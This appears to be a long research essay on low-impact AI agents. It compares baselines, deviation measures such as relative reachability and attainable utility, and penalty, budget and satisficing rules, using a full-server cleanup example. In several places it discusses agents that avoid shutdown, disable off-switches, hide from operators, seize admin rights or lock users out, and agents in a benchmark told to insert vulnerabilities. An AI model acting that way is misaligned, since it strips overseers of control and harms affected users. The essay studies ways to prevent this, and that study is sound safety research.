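Many tasks, such as keeping a server running, also have no finished state, and the agent earns its reward bit by bit. Finally, an agent that keeps earning reward after completing its task has a reason to avoid being shut down. Turner pointed out in a comment on Vika's post that a baseline equal to the present state would create a similar incentive, because a running agent would count its own shutdown as a large change.

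For tasks with rare rewards, Vika suggests restarting the baseline whenever the agent earns one. Taking the vase off the belt earns a reward, so the baseline restarts from there and the agent has nothing left to offset. The shopping agent earns no reward until it reaches the shop, so when it leaves, its baseline is still the undisturbed house and it closes the door. The agent still needs a rollout at each restart, because otherwise it could reach the shop just before the vase fell and the damage would not be counted.

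Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps at a time and compares the result with inaction over the same period. The agent would close the door if the period were long enough to include the gust of wind. It would not reverse changes it made months ago, which other people may since have built on. However, it could still put the vase back within a single period, and it would miss any harm that came after the period ended. Naiff and Goel expect that bad offsetting over a short time might not do too much damage, which is plausible for the door but not for a vase that breaks in five steps.

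### Putting a safe policy in place of the no-op

For the car, the obvious fix is to compare the agent with a sensible baseline, such as a controller that follows the road. Spilling coffee would then count as a departure, but steering round the bend would not. In the same discussion, Turner suggested a general version in which a simple "inaction policy" is trained to do what normally happens, and the main agent is penalised for departing from it at each step.

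Someone still has to specify that policy. Following the road doesn't help an agent that runs a power plant or a server. The rule is incomplete even for cars, because a controller that only follows the road will run red lights. Pulling over is safe on a country lane but dangerous in a tunnel. Each exception added to the fallback brings it closer to a complete driving policy. Lindner and colleagues say that experts can sometimes write a safe policy by hand, but that this can take a long time and is not always feasible. They regard designing safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before impact penalties can work there.

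A designed fallback also changes what a zero penalty means. When a commenter asked whether a baseline should reflect how good or bad the default is, Krakovna replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. On this view, a failed backup never counts against an idle agent, and only the task reward can give the agent a reason to act. But a fallback policy takes actions, and the agent is not penalized for any harm those actions would have done. If the fallback on the server imitated the operators, who wipe the archive one night in a hundred, the agent could wipe it on those nights without penalty.

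### Grading outcomes against the baseline

A baseline can also help people judge an agent after designing it. Much theoretical work measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible result, but a shortfall need not be harmful. For example, deleting the old logs is worse than compressing them but still better than leaving the server alone. Marklund and colleagues propose two reference values, one separating disappointing results from harmful ones and the other separating harmful results from catastrophes.

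They add a no-agent transition matrix, P∅, to the usual Markov decision process. It gives the probability of each next state when the designer has not deployed the agent, so other people's activity continues in it. Starting from the present state, it generates a sequence of states S₁, S₂ and so on. The baseline value is the expected total of the true reward r* along that sequence, with later steps discounted by γ:

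V∅ = E[Σ γᵗ r*(Sₜ₊₁)], summed from t = 0.

An agent is detrimental if its expected result is below V∅. This definition also covers a robot that knocks over one vase, so it needs a scale of severity. The worst possible result is a poor choice for the bottom of that scale, because a malicious agent would bring it about, while the usual worry is an agent that causes damage in pursuit of another goal.

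Marklund and colleagues use the orthogonal value, V⊥, instead. This is the expected total along a sequence of states that is statistically independent of what people want and has the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Roughly, it is the value of a world that nobody has arranged for human benefit. An expected result V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

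V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅.

One example compares the baseline value with the orthogonal value on a grid of 48 by 48 cells. The reward is high near one randomly placed cell, the good cell, and low near another, the bad cell. People have already moved the state close to the good cell and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, with 4.1 from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from expected further progress. The orthogonal value is 0 because the effects of the good and bad cells cancel out for a sequence chosen without regard to their locations. An agent that scores 7 is therefore about 0.1-catastrophic, and one that scores 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic.

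A drop of 7.8 points on a grid is not a catastrophe in any ordinary sense, so an example from the building game Minecraft is meant to show that the scale makes sense. Suppose people have spent years building a city there. A program of a dozen characters can fill the world with random blocks or with empty air, and either would erase the city. A program that short could hardly describe a fine city, or the city its designer would most detest. This part of the argument is informal and depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. The scale is also meaningless unless V∅ is above V⊥.

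On the server, a blank disk would be a very simple state. If losing everything on the server had a value of −1,000, and the baseline of leaving the agent idle had a value of 0, wiping the archive, at −90, would be 0.09-catastrophic. Compressing or deleting the logs would be beneficial.

The grade depends on an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, so a rare disaster can have little effect on it. A design that matches the baseline 99 times in 100 and falls to the orthogonal value once is only 0.01-catastrophic. If it did slightly better than the baseline the other 99 times, it could count as beneficial overall.

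Marklund and colleagues use the baseline only to evaluate performance, not as part of the agent's objective. The agent gains nothing by returning to the baseline, so the definition gives it no reason to take the sushi or put the vase back on the belt. The definition also doesn't restrain the agent, which may be maximising gigabytes while its designers evaluate it against the baseline.

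## Measuring how far an action departs from the baseline

When the server agent compresses the old logs, it changes the pattern of bits on the disk, keeps the fan running a little longer and warms the room slightly. These are all changes compared with leaving the server alone, though almost none of them matter. A designer who has chosen a baseline therefore still needs a deviation measure, a function d that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. In the disk-space example, those numbers were assumed.

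Switching an AI on moves particles that would otherwise have stayed put, and the differences spread and grow. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of low impact. People want the AI to have no *important* impact, but importance is hard to define. In one of their examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. The voter then votes for Alice, who wins a very close election. They would still call this low impact, because many trifles could have swung such an election. They therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes, as predicted in advance, instead of the outcomes themselves.

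### Twenty billion questions

Their first proposal describes each possible world w by a long list V(w) of coarse facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world. If X means that the AI was switched on, then

impact = max over w of |P(V(w) given X) − P(V(w) given ¬X)|.

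The hope is that with millions or billions of varied facts on the list, an AI could not gain much power without affecting some of them. The agent only needs to estimate how its presence would change the probabilities of these facts, so nobody has to measure the facts themselves. The designers must leave out any fact tied too closely to the AI, such as its electricity use.

Taking the maximum works badly when the list of facts is long. Imagine 100 yes-or-no facts, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. An AI that takes control of 50 of them and fixes the answers raises the probability of any particular list of answers from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to at most 2⁻⁵⁰, so its measured impact is less than 10⁻¹⁵. Half the sum of the differences over all possible lists of answers would be almost 1. But with billions of facts, this measure would also come close to 1 if the AI nudged each fact very slightly. Armstrong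 and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work, but they don't choose one.

They sketch two other measures. One is the largest difference, across a large set of utility functions, between the expected value of the future with the AI and without it. The other is the fraction of all the data about the future that an ideal observer would need before it could tell, at odds of about ten to one, whether the AI had been switched on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't work here because a world in which the AI is on has probability zero given that it is off, which makes the divergence infinite. They didn't report experiments on any of these ideas, but later researchers developed something close to the measure that uses many utility functions.

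### What the agent can still reach

Moving a vase across a table matters less than breaking it, and one reason is that somebody can move it back. Reachability measures build on this. Let N be the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y, and let γ be a discount factor no greater than 1. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ].

When γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y, so only irreversible changes count. When γ is below 1, changes that take a long time to reverse also count.

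The simplest such measure is unreachability, 1 − R(s; s′), where R(s; s′) is how easily the baseline state s′ can be reached from the actual state s. Any irreversible act raises unreachability to its maximum of 1, so further damage can't increase it. For example, once an agent has broken eggs to make an omelette, setting the kitchen on fire would add no penalty.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks at every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss of reachability over the whole set of states S:

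d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

Suppose a vase can stand on the left, stand on the right or lie broken, and in the baseline it stands on the left. From there the agent can reach all three states. If the agent breaks the vase, only the broken state remains reachable, so with γ = 1 the agent loses two of the three states and d = (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. If the agent moves the vase to the right, all three states remain reachable and d = 0. With γ = 0.9 and one step per change, d is about 0.03 for moving the vase and 0.63 for breaking it.

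The penalty grows with how much the agent destroys, as intended, but each additional loss adds much less than the one before. Two such vases have nine joint states. Breaking one leaves three of them reachable, for a penalty of 6/9, and breaking both leaves one, for a penalty of 8/9. In general, breaking k vases gives a penalty of 1 − 3⁻ᵏ. The second vase adds 0.22 and the tenth adds 0.00003, so if an agent has a good reason to break a few vases, the penalty gives it almost no reason to spare the rest. Giving some states more weight than others, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest as future work, might correct this.

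Krakovna and colleagues reject penalising a loss of empowerment, a measure of how much control the agent has over future states, because empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reliably reach and not on which ones. If an agent smashed a vase but gained access to a dish of sushi, its empowerment could stay the same. Relative reachability compares the two situations state by state, so new options do not cancel lost ones.

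### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it does not pursue but must remain about as able to pursue as before. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected total the agent could collect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now. The penalty for a is

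Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The division is there because the units of a reward are arbitrary. It works if all the auxiliary rewards are positive.

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 4, 5 and 1 after the no-op and 4, 2 and 3 after some action. The changes are 0, −3 and +2. Their absolute sizes add up to 5 and the no-op values add up to 10, so the penalty is 5/10 = 0.5. If only losses count, the penalty is 3/10 = 0.3.

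Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, as well as losses, because an agent could gain ability by avoiding shutdown. If the agent expects its operators to switch it off, its prospects under every auxiliary goal are poor after the no-op. Hiding from the operators or disabling the switch improves those prospects, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage either action, while a penalty on any change does. The same reasoning applies to an agent that gives itself administrator rights on every server in a company. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty also hinders desirable changes. An agent that repairs a failed disk makes many goals easier to achieve, and would be penalised as if it had done damage.

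Relative reachability and attainable utility turn out to be two settings of one formula. Krakovna and colleagues call it a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)).

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| What x ranges over | All states | The auxiliary reward functions |
| Vₓ(s) | How reachable x is from s | The most reward x the agent could collect from s |
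| Weight wₓ | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of reward functions |
| f(difference) | The loss, or 0 if there is a gain | The absolute size of the change |

AUP's scaling changes only the weights. Either measure can count only losses or all changes, since the last row is a separate choice. If each auxiliary reward is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can collect it only once, attainable utility becomes a form of relative reachability. With three such rewards, the attainable utilities are 1, 1 and 1 while the vase stands and 0, 0 and 1 once it is broken, so the average loss is again 2/3.

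AUP is attractive because its auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1 and found that five such functions were enough to prevent side effects in a small test world. The vase example shows why this can work. Breaking the vase lowers the reward attainable under a random function unless that function gives its highest reward to the broken state, which has a probability of 1/3. The probability that all five functions do so is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%.

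The argument gets weaker in a larger world. Ten vases have 59,049 joint states, so if breaking a vase rules out the best state for a random goal defined over all of them, another state is nearly always almost as good. Ignoring travel time, breaking one of ten vases lowers the best attainable reward by only about 0.00003 on average, compared with 0.25 when there is a single vase. Using goals that each concern one part of the world would avoid this problem. With one goal per vase, each worth 1 if its vase is standing, breaking k of n vases lowers the average attainable reward by k/n, so the tenth counts as much as the first. This approach requires someone to decide that vases are the parts that matter.

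### Future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from a simple assumption about why side effects are bad, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. They treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and begins wherever the first one ended. The agent earns an extra reward, proportional to

Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ], with N the number of steps needed to complete it from s. They use the simplest possible set of tasks, in which the agent has to reach some particular state and every state is equally likely to be the target. Rewarding an agent only for being able to return to the starting state, an older method, is the special case with a single future task.

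To avoid rewarding interference, the method adds an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state. A future task counts as complete only when both agents have completed it. In a deterministic world, if the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the task is worth γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The real agent therefore gets no credit for making a task easier than it would have been by default.

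Relative reachability's penalty for the same task is γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′). The first term depends only on the baseline, and the agent cannot influence it under the initial inaction baseline, so lowering the penalty is the same as raising the reward. An undiscounted future task is worth 1 on average with the vase standing and 1/3 with it broken, a difference of 2/3, as before. The 2020 method therefore has the same problem with the tenth vase as relative reachability, but it provides a reason for the formula and can use a small sample of tasks instead of comparing all pairs of states.

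### Tests in gridworlds

The early experiments took place in gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares and each level tests for one kind of mistake. In the 2019 version of their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility under three baselines. Two of their levels were the sushi restaurant and the vase on a conveyor belt. In a third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. Pushing it right is also irreversible, because the agent ends up on the wrong side to push it back, but it leaves far more states reachable. In the last level, the agent can disable an off-switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal.

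The agents learned by trial and error for 10,000 episodes, with 20 repetitions. The table lists the levels each version failed.

| Deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Box | Box; vase if γ < 1 | Box |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Sushi | Off-switch; vase if γ < 1 | None |
| Relative reachability, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |
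| Attainable utility, losses only | Sushi | Off-switch; vase with mixed results | None |
| Attainable utility, all changes | Sushi | Vase | None |

They did not run the off-switch level with the stepwise baseline. For each version, they chose the penalty weight that gave the best true performance, so a failure in the table means that no weight they tried worked. A real designer could not observe true performance and so could not choose the weight this way.

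Unreachability fails the box level under every baseline because it gives both ways of moving the box a score of 1. The other failures depend on the baseline and on whether gains count, but hardly on whether the agent preserves states or rewards.

Turner and colleagues found much the same in 2019 on five levels. On four of them, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding one thing: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. On the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level, and AUP used 30 random auxiliary rewards.

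| Agent | Levels failed |
|---|---|
| AUP (stepwise inaction, all changes) | None |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP with the initial inaction baseline | Vase |
| AUP counting losses only | Off-switch |
| AUP without a model to plan with | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability (initial inaction, losses only) | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

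AUP did better than relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues credit to AUP's baseline and the fact that it counts gains. They expected relative reachability to pass all five levels with the same two settings. The two AUP variants that borrow one of relative reachability's settings fail exactly the same levels as relative reachability.

The 2020 experiments on future tasks added harder puzzles in which the agent collects coins by moving boxes out of the way. The coins vanish when collected, so the task can't be reversed. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the start therefore lost that reward whatever it did. It jammed as many boxes against walls as an agent with no extra reward, two per episode in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger. The exact future-task agent jammed none in the smaller puzzle and ran out of memory on the larger one. A neural-network approximation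 jammed an average of 0.53 boxes in the smaller puzzle and 1.04 in the larger. Krakovna and colleagues set the weight of the extra reward as high as the task allowed. Unlike the tuning in the relative reachability experiments, this rule doesn't require knowing the side effects.

These levels show that a given incentive exists, and they are small enough that anyone can see why. They provide little evidence about harms nobody thought of, because the researchers built each level around a mistake they already had in mind.

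### SafeLife and a single random goal

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a much larger environment with billions of possible states. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Some levels contain random events, and an agent can destroy a fragile pattern by walking up to it. The agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked places or for removing red cells, but nothing for the green patterns that were also in the levels. The side-effect score was the distance between where the green cells were at the end of an episode and where they would have been if the level had evolved without the agent.

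Learning one value function for each of many random goals would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a single goal.

1. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network learned to compress each of those views into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward. It had no meaning that anyone had chosen.
3. For a million steps, another network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain from each situation.
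4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task, with a penalty for changing its ability to obtain the auxiliary reward.

The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Both agents trained for five million steps on three of the tasks and for six million on the building task with more green cells.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's |
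|---|---|---:|
| Build patterns, easy | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

A single meaningless goal worked surprisingly well. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder for an agent to achieve, so the damage would show up under almost any goal. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, which would explain the higher rewards.

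A simpler penalty was based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. It prevented more side effects than AUP on the red-cell task and on the building task with more green cells, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the starting state was no longer a sensible baseline, and the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

The size of the effect varied between sets of runs. A second set on the easy building task, with the same settings, left just over half of the side effects instead of 28%. The agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise as the number of training levels grew, although AUP still beat the unpenalised agent. Extra auxiliary goals had improved results in the gridworlds, but using four or eight did not do so here. The penalty also gives no protection while the agent is still learning.

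### Language-model agents

All of those agents learned a small world from scratch. A language-model agent on a real server has no list of states and no value function for each auxiliary goal, so none of the formulas applies to it directly. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found a descendant of AUP but no test of relative reachability or future tasks on such agents, though such tests may exist.

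Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the shape of the AUP penalty but replace the attainable values with scores from other models. If qᵢ(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players face moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated about five available actions at each step for usefulness, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no no-op, so the baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations. After each step the system adjusted the penalty weight to keep avoidable violations near a target rate. In one game, ten runs of 100 steps gave these averages:

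| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

In the games, violations fell by about two-fifths at the loosest target, with no visible loss of reward. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5, the same model that played the games, judged whether violations had occurred. The method also limited the rate of sabotaged patches on a coding benchmark where the researchers had told the agent to insert vulnerabilities.

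This is good evidence that a penalty for departing from a baseline can steer a language-model agent, but it is weaker evidence for AUP's original idea. The five overseers score hand-picked ethical qualities, and they rate the action itself instead of what the agent could do afterwards. AUP's use of the absolute difference also makes less sense here. Penalising gains in ability discourages an agent from seizing power, but in this setting an action that the overseers consider *more* honest than the baseline is penalised too.

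*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of office agents, counts any change the user did not authorise as a side effect, without measuring its distance from the baseline. Across 201 tasks and 11 models, side effects occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. By this standard, compressing the old logs without the server owner's permission is a side effect, however small the change, while deleting them with her permission is not.

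### Can a measure of impact be neutral about values?

A deviation measure is supposed to spare designers from listing everything people care about. The objection is that you can't tell whether a change is bad from its size. Armstrong and Levinstein concede this, writing that people want low *negative* impact and that nobody can successfully define the negative impacts in advance.

The server example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the agent's model of the server records whether the temporary files are present, whether the logs are plain, compressed or deleted, and whether the archive is intact. The model then has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 states. The agent can reverse compression but not deletion.

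| Option | Undiscounted relative reachability | Harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing (∅) | 0 | 0 |
| A: clear temporary files | 0.50 | 0 |
| B: compress old logs | 0 | 0 |
| C: delete old logs | 0.67 | 5 |
| D: wipe the shared archive | 0.50 | 100 |

The measure is right about compression, but it rates wiping the archive as no worse than clearing the temporary files, and better than deleting the logs. If the model listed ten folders in the archive separately, wiping it would score 0.999. Clearing the temporary files would score the same if the model listed ten of them. The ranking depends on how much detail somebody chose to include about each part of the server, and a sensible person would include the most detail about the parts people care about.

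Every measure has a place where such judgements come in: the choice of questions in the twenty billion questions, the auxiliary goals in AUP, and the probability of each task in future tasks. The researchers often suggest making such judgements there. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, and Turner and colleagues expect that in complicated settings a few goals related to the agent's work would do better than random ones. Even in SafeLife, where the auxiliary goal meant nothing, the researchers decided that the agent ought to leave green cells alone.

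The best defence of a neutral measure is that Turner and colleagues meant it to keep designers able to notice and correct a wrongly specified goal, not to recognise harm. This requires only that the agent has not made the right goal unachievable in the meantime, and an agent that keeps many options open will often keep that one open too. I find this convincing for damage like a smashed vase, which spoils a wide range of plans, but less convincing when the harm falls on somebody else. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes both AUP and future tasks as depending on the agent's *own* abilities. If the server agent locks every colleague out, it can still do everything it could before, including letting them back in, so neither method need register much change. Some researchers have instead tried to preserve other people's abilities, for instance by rewarding an agent according to an estimate of a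 person's empowerment. The agent then has to know who those people are and what they can do.

Rohin Shah and colleagues gave a different reply in 2019. They accept that an agent needs to know something about human values, but argue that it can learn much of this from its surroundings, because people have arranged those surroundings to suit themselves. Turner and colleagues illustrate the idea with vases. If a room that people use still contains intact vases, its users have evidently taken care not to knock them over, and the agent can infer without being told that it should be careful too.

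The inference is strongest where things would have gone wrong without effort. An intact vase in a busy hallway is good evidence of care, but old logs stay on a disk whether or not anybody wants them. The present arrangement also includes the full disk, which nobody wants. The method also requires a list of features and assumes that what people value is a weighted sum of them. Krakovna and colleagues add that it uses the starting state as its baseline, so they would expect it to interfere with changes that other people make later.

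## Combining task and baseline: penalties, budgets and margins

Each option a has a proxy score U(a) and a departure d(a) from the baseline of leaving the server alone. The option with the highest proxy score is usually not the one closest to the baseline. For example, wiping the shared archive frees 400 GB but departs from the baseline by 60, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. The table shows the four main ways designers can turn these two numbers into a decision.

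| Rule | What the agent does | Settings at which it compresses the logs (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximises U(a) − λ × d(a) | λ between 6.52 and 10 |
| Budget | Maximises U(a) among options with d(a) at or below a cap | Cap from 2 to just under 8 |
| Least-impact satisficing | Minimises d(a) among options with U(a) ≥ τ | τ above 12 and up to 22 |
| Margin | Acts only if U(a) − U(∅) ≥ m, and minimises d(a) among the actions that pass | m above 12 and up to 22 |

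### A price for each unit of departure

Researchers usually subtract an impact penalty, weighted by λ (lambda), from the task reward. In the full-disk example, λ is the number of gigabytes the agent has to gain to justify one more unit of departure from the baseline. The penalised scores at five values of λ are as follows.

| λ | ∅ | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 20 | 22 | 340 | D |
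| 6 | 0 | 6 | 10 | −18 | 40 | D |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 8 | −26 | −20 | B |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −58 | −260 | A |
| 13 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −74 | −380 | ∅ |

The agent wipes the archive at every λ below 6.52. It compresses the logs between 6.52 and 10, clears the temporary files between 10 and 12, and does nothing above 12. At 6.52 it switches from the worst option, with a true worth of −90, to the best, with a true worth of 10. A designer who raises λ gradually from zero sees no change in the agent's choice until 6.52. The agent doesn't delete the logs at any λ, because deletion beats compression only below 1.33, where wiping the archive beats both.

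The useful range of λ also depends on the size of the archive, which is irrelevant to the backup. If the archive held more than 602 GB and wiping it still counted as a departure of 60, no λ would make the agent compress the logs. Above 720 GB, the agent would either wipe the archive or do nothing, depending on λ.

Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified. This reading supports choosing a high λ when in doubt, but it doesn't determine how many gigabytes should offset one unit of departure.

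Some problems have no good λ. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for its production rate and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Because the penalty ignores toxicity, the agent may prefer a reaction that releases a little poison to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. At a high λ the plant stands idle, and at a lower one the agent may release the poison.

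### Starting high and working down

The usual advice is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. At a high enough λ the agent does nothing, so its first useful plan should also be modest.

Turner has proved several results about this procedure. An option with a higher score and a larger departure overtakes another when λ falls below the extra score divided by the extra departure. In the disk example, clearing temporary files overtakes doing nothing at 12/1 = 12, compression overtakes clearing at 10/1 = 10, and wiping the archive overtakes compression at 378/58 ≈ 6.52. As λ falls, each switch adds less score per unit of departure than the one before. When λ is close enough to zero, the agent acts as an ordinary maximiser.

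Safety depends on the gap between the useful plan and the catastrophe. Here λ can fall from 10 to 6.52, a factor of 1.53, before the agent switches from compression to wiping the archive. A designer who never cuts λ by more than a third at a time can't skip this useful range. If the designer instead starts at 100 and keeps halving λ, the agent stays idle at 50, 25 and 12.5, then wipes the archive at 6.25. Lindner and colleagues warn of this jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour. They also report Armstrong and Levinstein's observation that the range of useful values can be very small and hard to find safely.

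Turner gave a condition that guarantees a gap without requiring a list of every plan. Once λ is low enough to guarantee a useful plan, it can fall by at least a certain factor before the agent chooses a catastrophe. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, that factor is the smallest departure of any catastrophe divided by the largest departure of any reasonable plan, multiplied by the difference in score between the best and worst reasonable plans. If catastrophes have ten times the departure of reasonable plans, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in score by 0.3, the factor is 3.

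On the full disk this condition gives no protection. Wiping the archive departs from the baseline 30 times as far as compression does, but on a scale where 400 GB counts as 1, scores of 20 and 22 GB differ by only 0.005. The factor is 30 × 0.005 = 0.15, and a factor below 1 guarantees nothing. The archive's inflated score sets the top of the scale, so the reasonable plans all score close together near the bottom. Designers want a penalty mainly to guard against inflated scores, but the guarantee is weakest when scores are inflated.

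The procedure would be safer if the agent reported its plan at each λ without carrying it out. Moving λ too far would then do no harm, provided the report was accurate.

### A cap on departure

A budget replaces the penalty with a limit. If the cap is below 1, the agent can only do nothing, and at 1 it can clear the temporary files. The agent compresses the logs if the cap is at least 2 and below 8, deletes them from 8 to just under 60, and wipes the archive at 60 or above. Every cap from 2 to just under 60 gives a true worth of 5 or 10. The largest of these caps is about 30 times the smallest, while the largest useful λ was only 1.5 times the smallest, so a designer can choose a cap much less precisely than λ.

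A cap on departure can select log deletion, but no value of λ can. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain the general reason in *Position*. If the options are plotted with departure on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical, a penalty can pick only those that would touch a string stretched over the points from above. At log deletion's departure of 8, the string between compression and wiping the archive is at 61 GB, far above log deletion's 30 GB. A cap can pick any option that scores higher than every option with a smaller departure.

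They give an example in which no penalty weight gives the right answer. The task is to make cos x as small as possible, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. The best allowed x is where sin x equals ε. Suppose the designer instead minimises cos x + c × sin x, where c is the penalty weight. Every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which respects the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. At c = 1 these two extremes tie.

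Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalty coefficients take a lot of computation to tune. In one case, it took seven training runs to find a coefficient that made about half of a neural network's parameters zero, whereas a method that works with the limit directly can do this in one. They argue that penalties are also easier to relax unnoticed than stated limits, because lowering a safety coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

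These arguments are strongest for limits with a natural unit, such as a phone's memory. A departure of 8 has no obvious meaning, so a cap on impact needs calibrating too. Ramirez and colleagues grant that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a system may stay within a limit during training but exceed it on new data, and that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

The cap also has to apply to every outcome, not to the average. If the agent may randomize between actions and only its *expected* departure has to stay at or below 10, its best plan is to wipe the archive with probability 0.14 and compress the logs otherwise. This plan frees 74 GB on average, but its true worth is −3.8.

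The agent still maximises within the cap. With a cap of 8, it deletes logs that it could have compressed, because deletion frees more space and the cap allows it.

### The smallest change that does the job

Least-impact satisficing removes this incentive to use up the allowance. The agent discards every option that scores below the threshold τ, then takes the remaining option with the smallest departure. At τ = 20, compression, deletion and wiping all pass, with departures of 2, 8 and 60, so the agent compresses the logs. Choosing uniformly among the options that pass the same threshold was worth −25.

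The rule needs a good τ but no λ. A good τ is easier to find when the task has a definite finish. The backup, for example, needs 20 GB however large the archive is. But the rule doesn't limit how big a change the agent may make when the task is demanding. At τ = 25 the agent deletes the logs, and at τ = 50 it wipes the archive, because nothing else frees enough space.

Adding a cap solves this. With τ = 50 and a cap of 10, no option qualifies, so the agent can stop and ask. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that a large measured impact could prompt a request for the designer's feedback instead of reducing the reward.

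The choice is also only as good as the deviation measure. In the twelve-state model of the server, deleting the logs had a relative reachability score of 0.67 and wiping the archive had a score of 0.50, so an agent using those scores with τ = 25 would wipe the archive. A capable agent that minimises d would also tend to exploit flaws in the measure. Arbital's remedy of accepting any fairly low impact works here, since only compression meets a requirement of at least 20 GB and a departure of at most 5.

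### A margin over doing nothing

A threshold on free space applies to the final amount, regardless of what freed it, while a margin counts only the space the agent adds. The difference matters when something else is about to free up space.

Suppose a scheduled purge will free 25 GB before the backup, whatever the agent does. Doing nothing then meets an absolute threshold of 20 GB, so an agent with that threshold leaves the server alone. Compressing the logs would free another 22 GB, for a total of 47 GB. An agent that must improve on doing nothing by a margin of 20 GB therefore compresses them, although nobody needs the space. The table compares the two rules for different purges, assuming the purge and the agent would clear different files.

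| Space the purge will free | Threshold of 20 GB on the total | Margin of 20 GB over doing nothing |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 GB | B | B |
| 10 GB | A | B |
| 25 GB | Nothing | B |

The result under the margin rule is the same each time because the purge adds equally to both sides of the comparison. For a task with a fixed need, this makes the agent intervene too much, though compression happens to be harmless. Counting only the first 20 GB of free space would stop the agent from compressing when the purge frees 25 GB. But if the purge freed 10 GB, no action could add more than another 10 GB to the count, too little to meet the margin, and the agent would let the backup fail.

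Margins make more sense when extra results are always worth something and acting has a downside that the score leaves out. A purchasing agent might switch suppliers only if doing so saves at least 5%, since each switch disrupts the people who use the goods.

### Requiring evidence of an improvement

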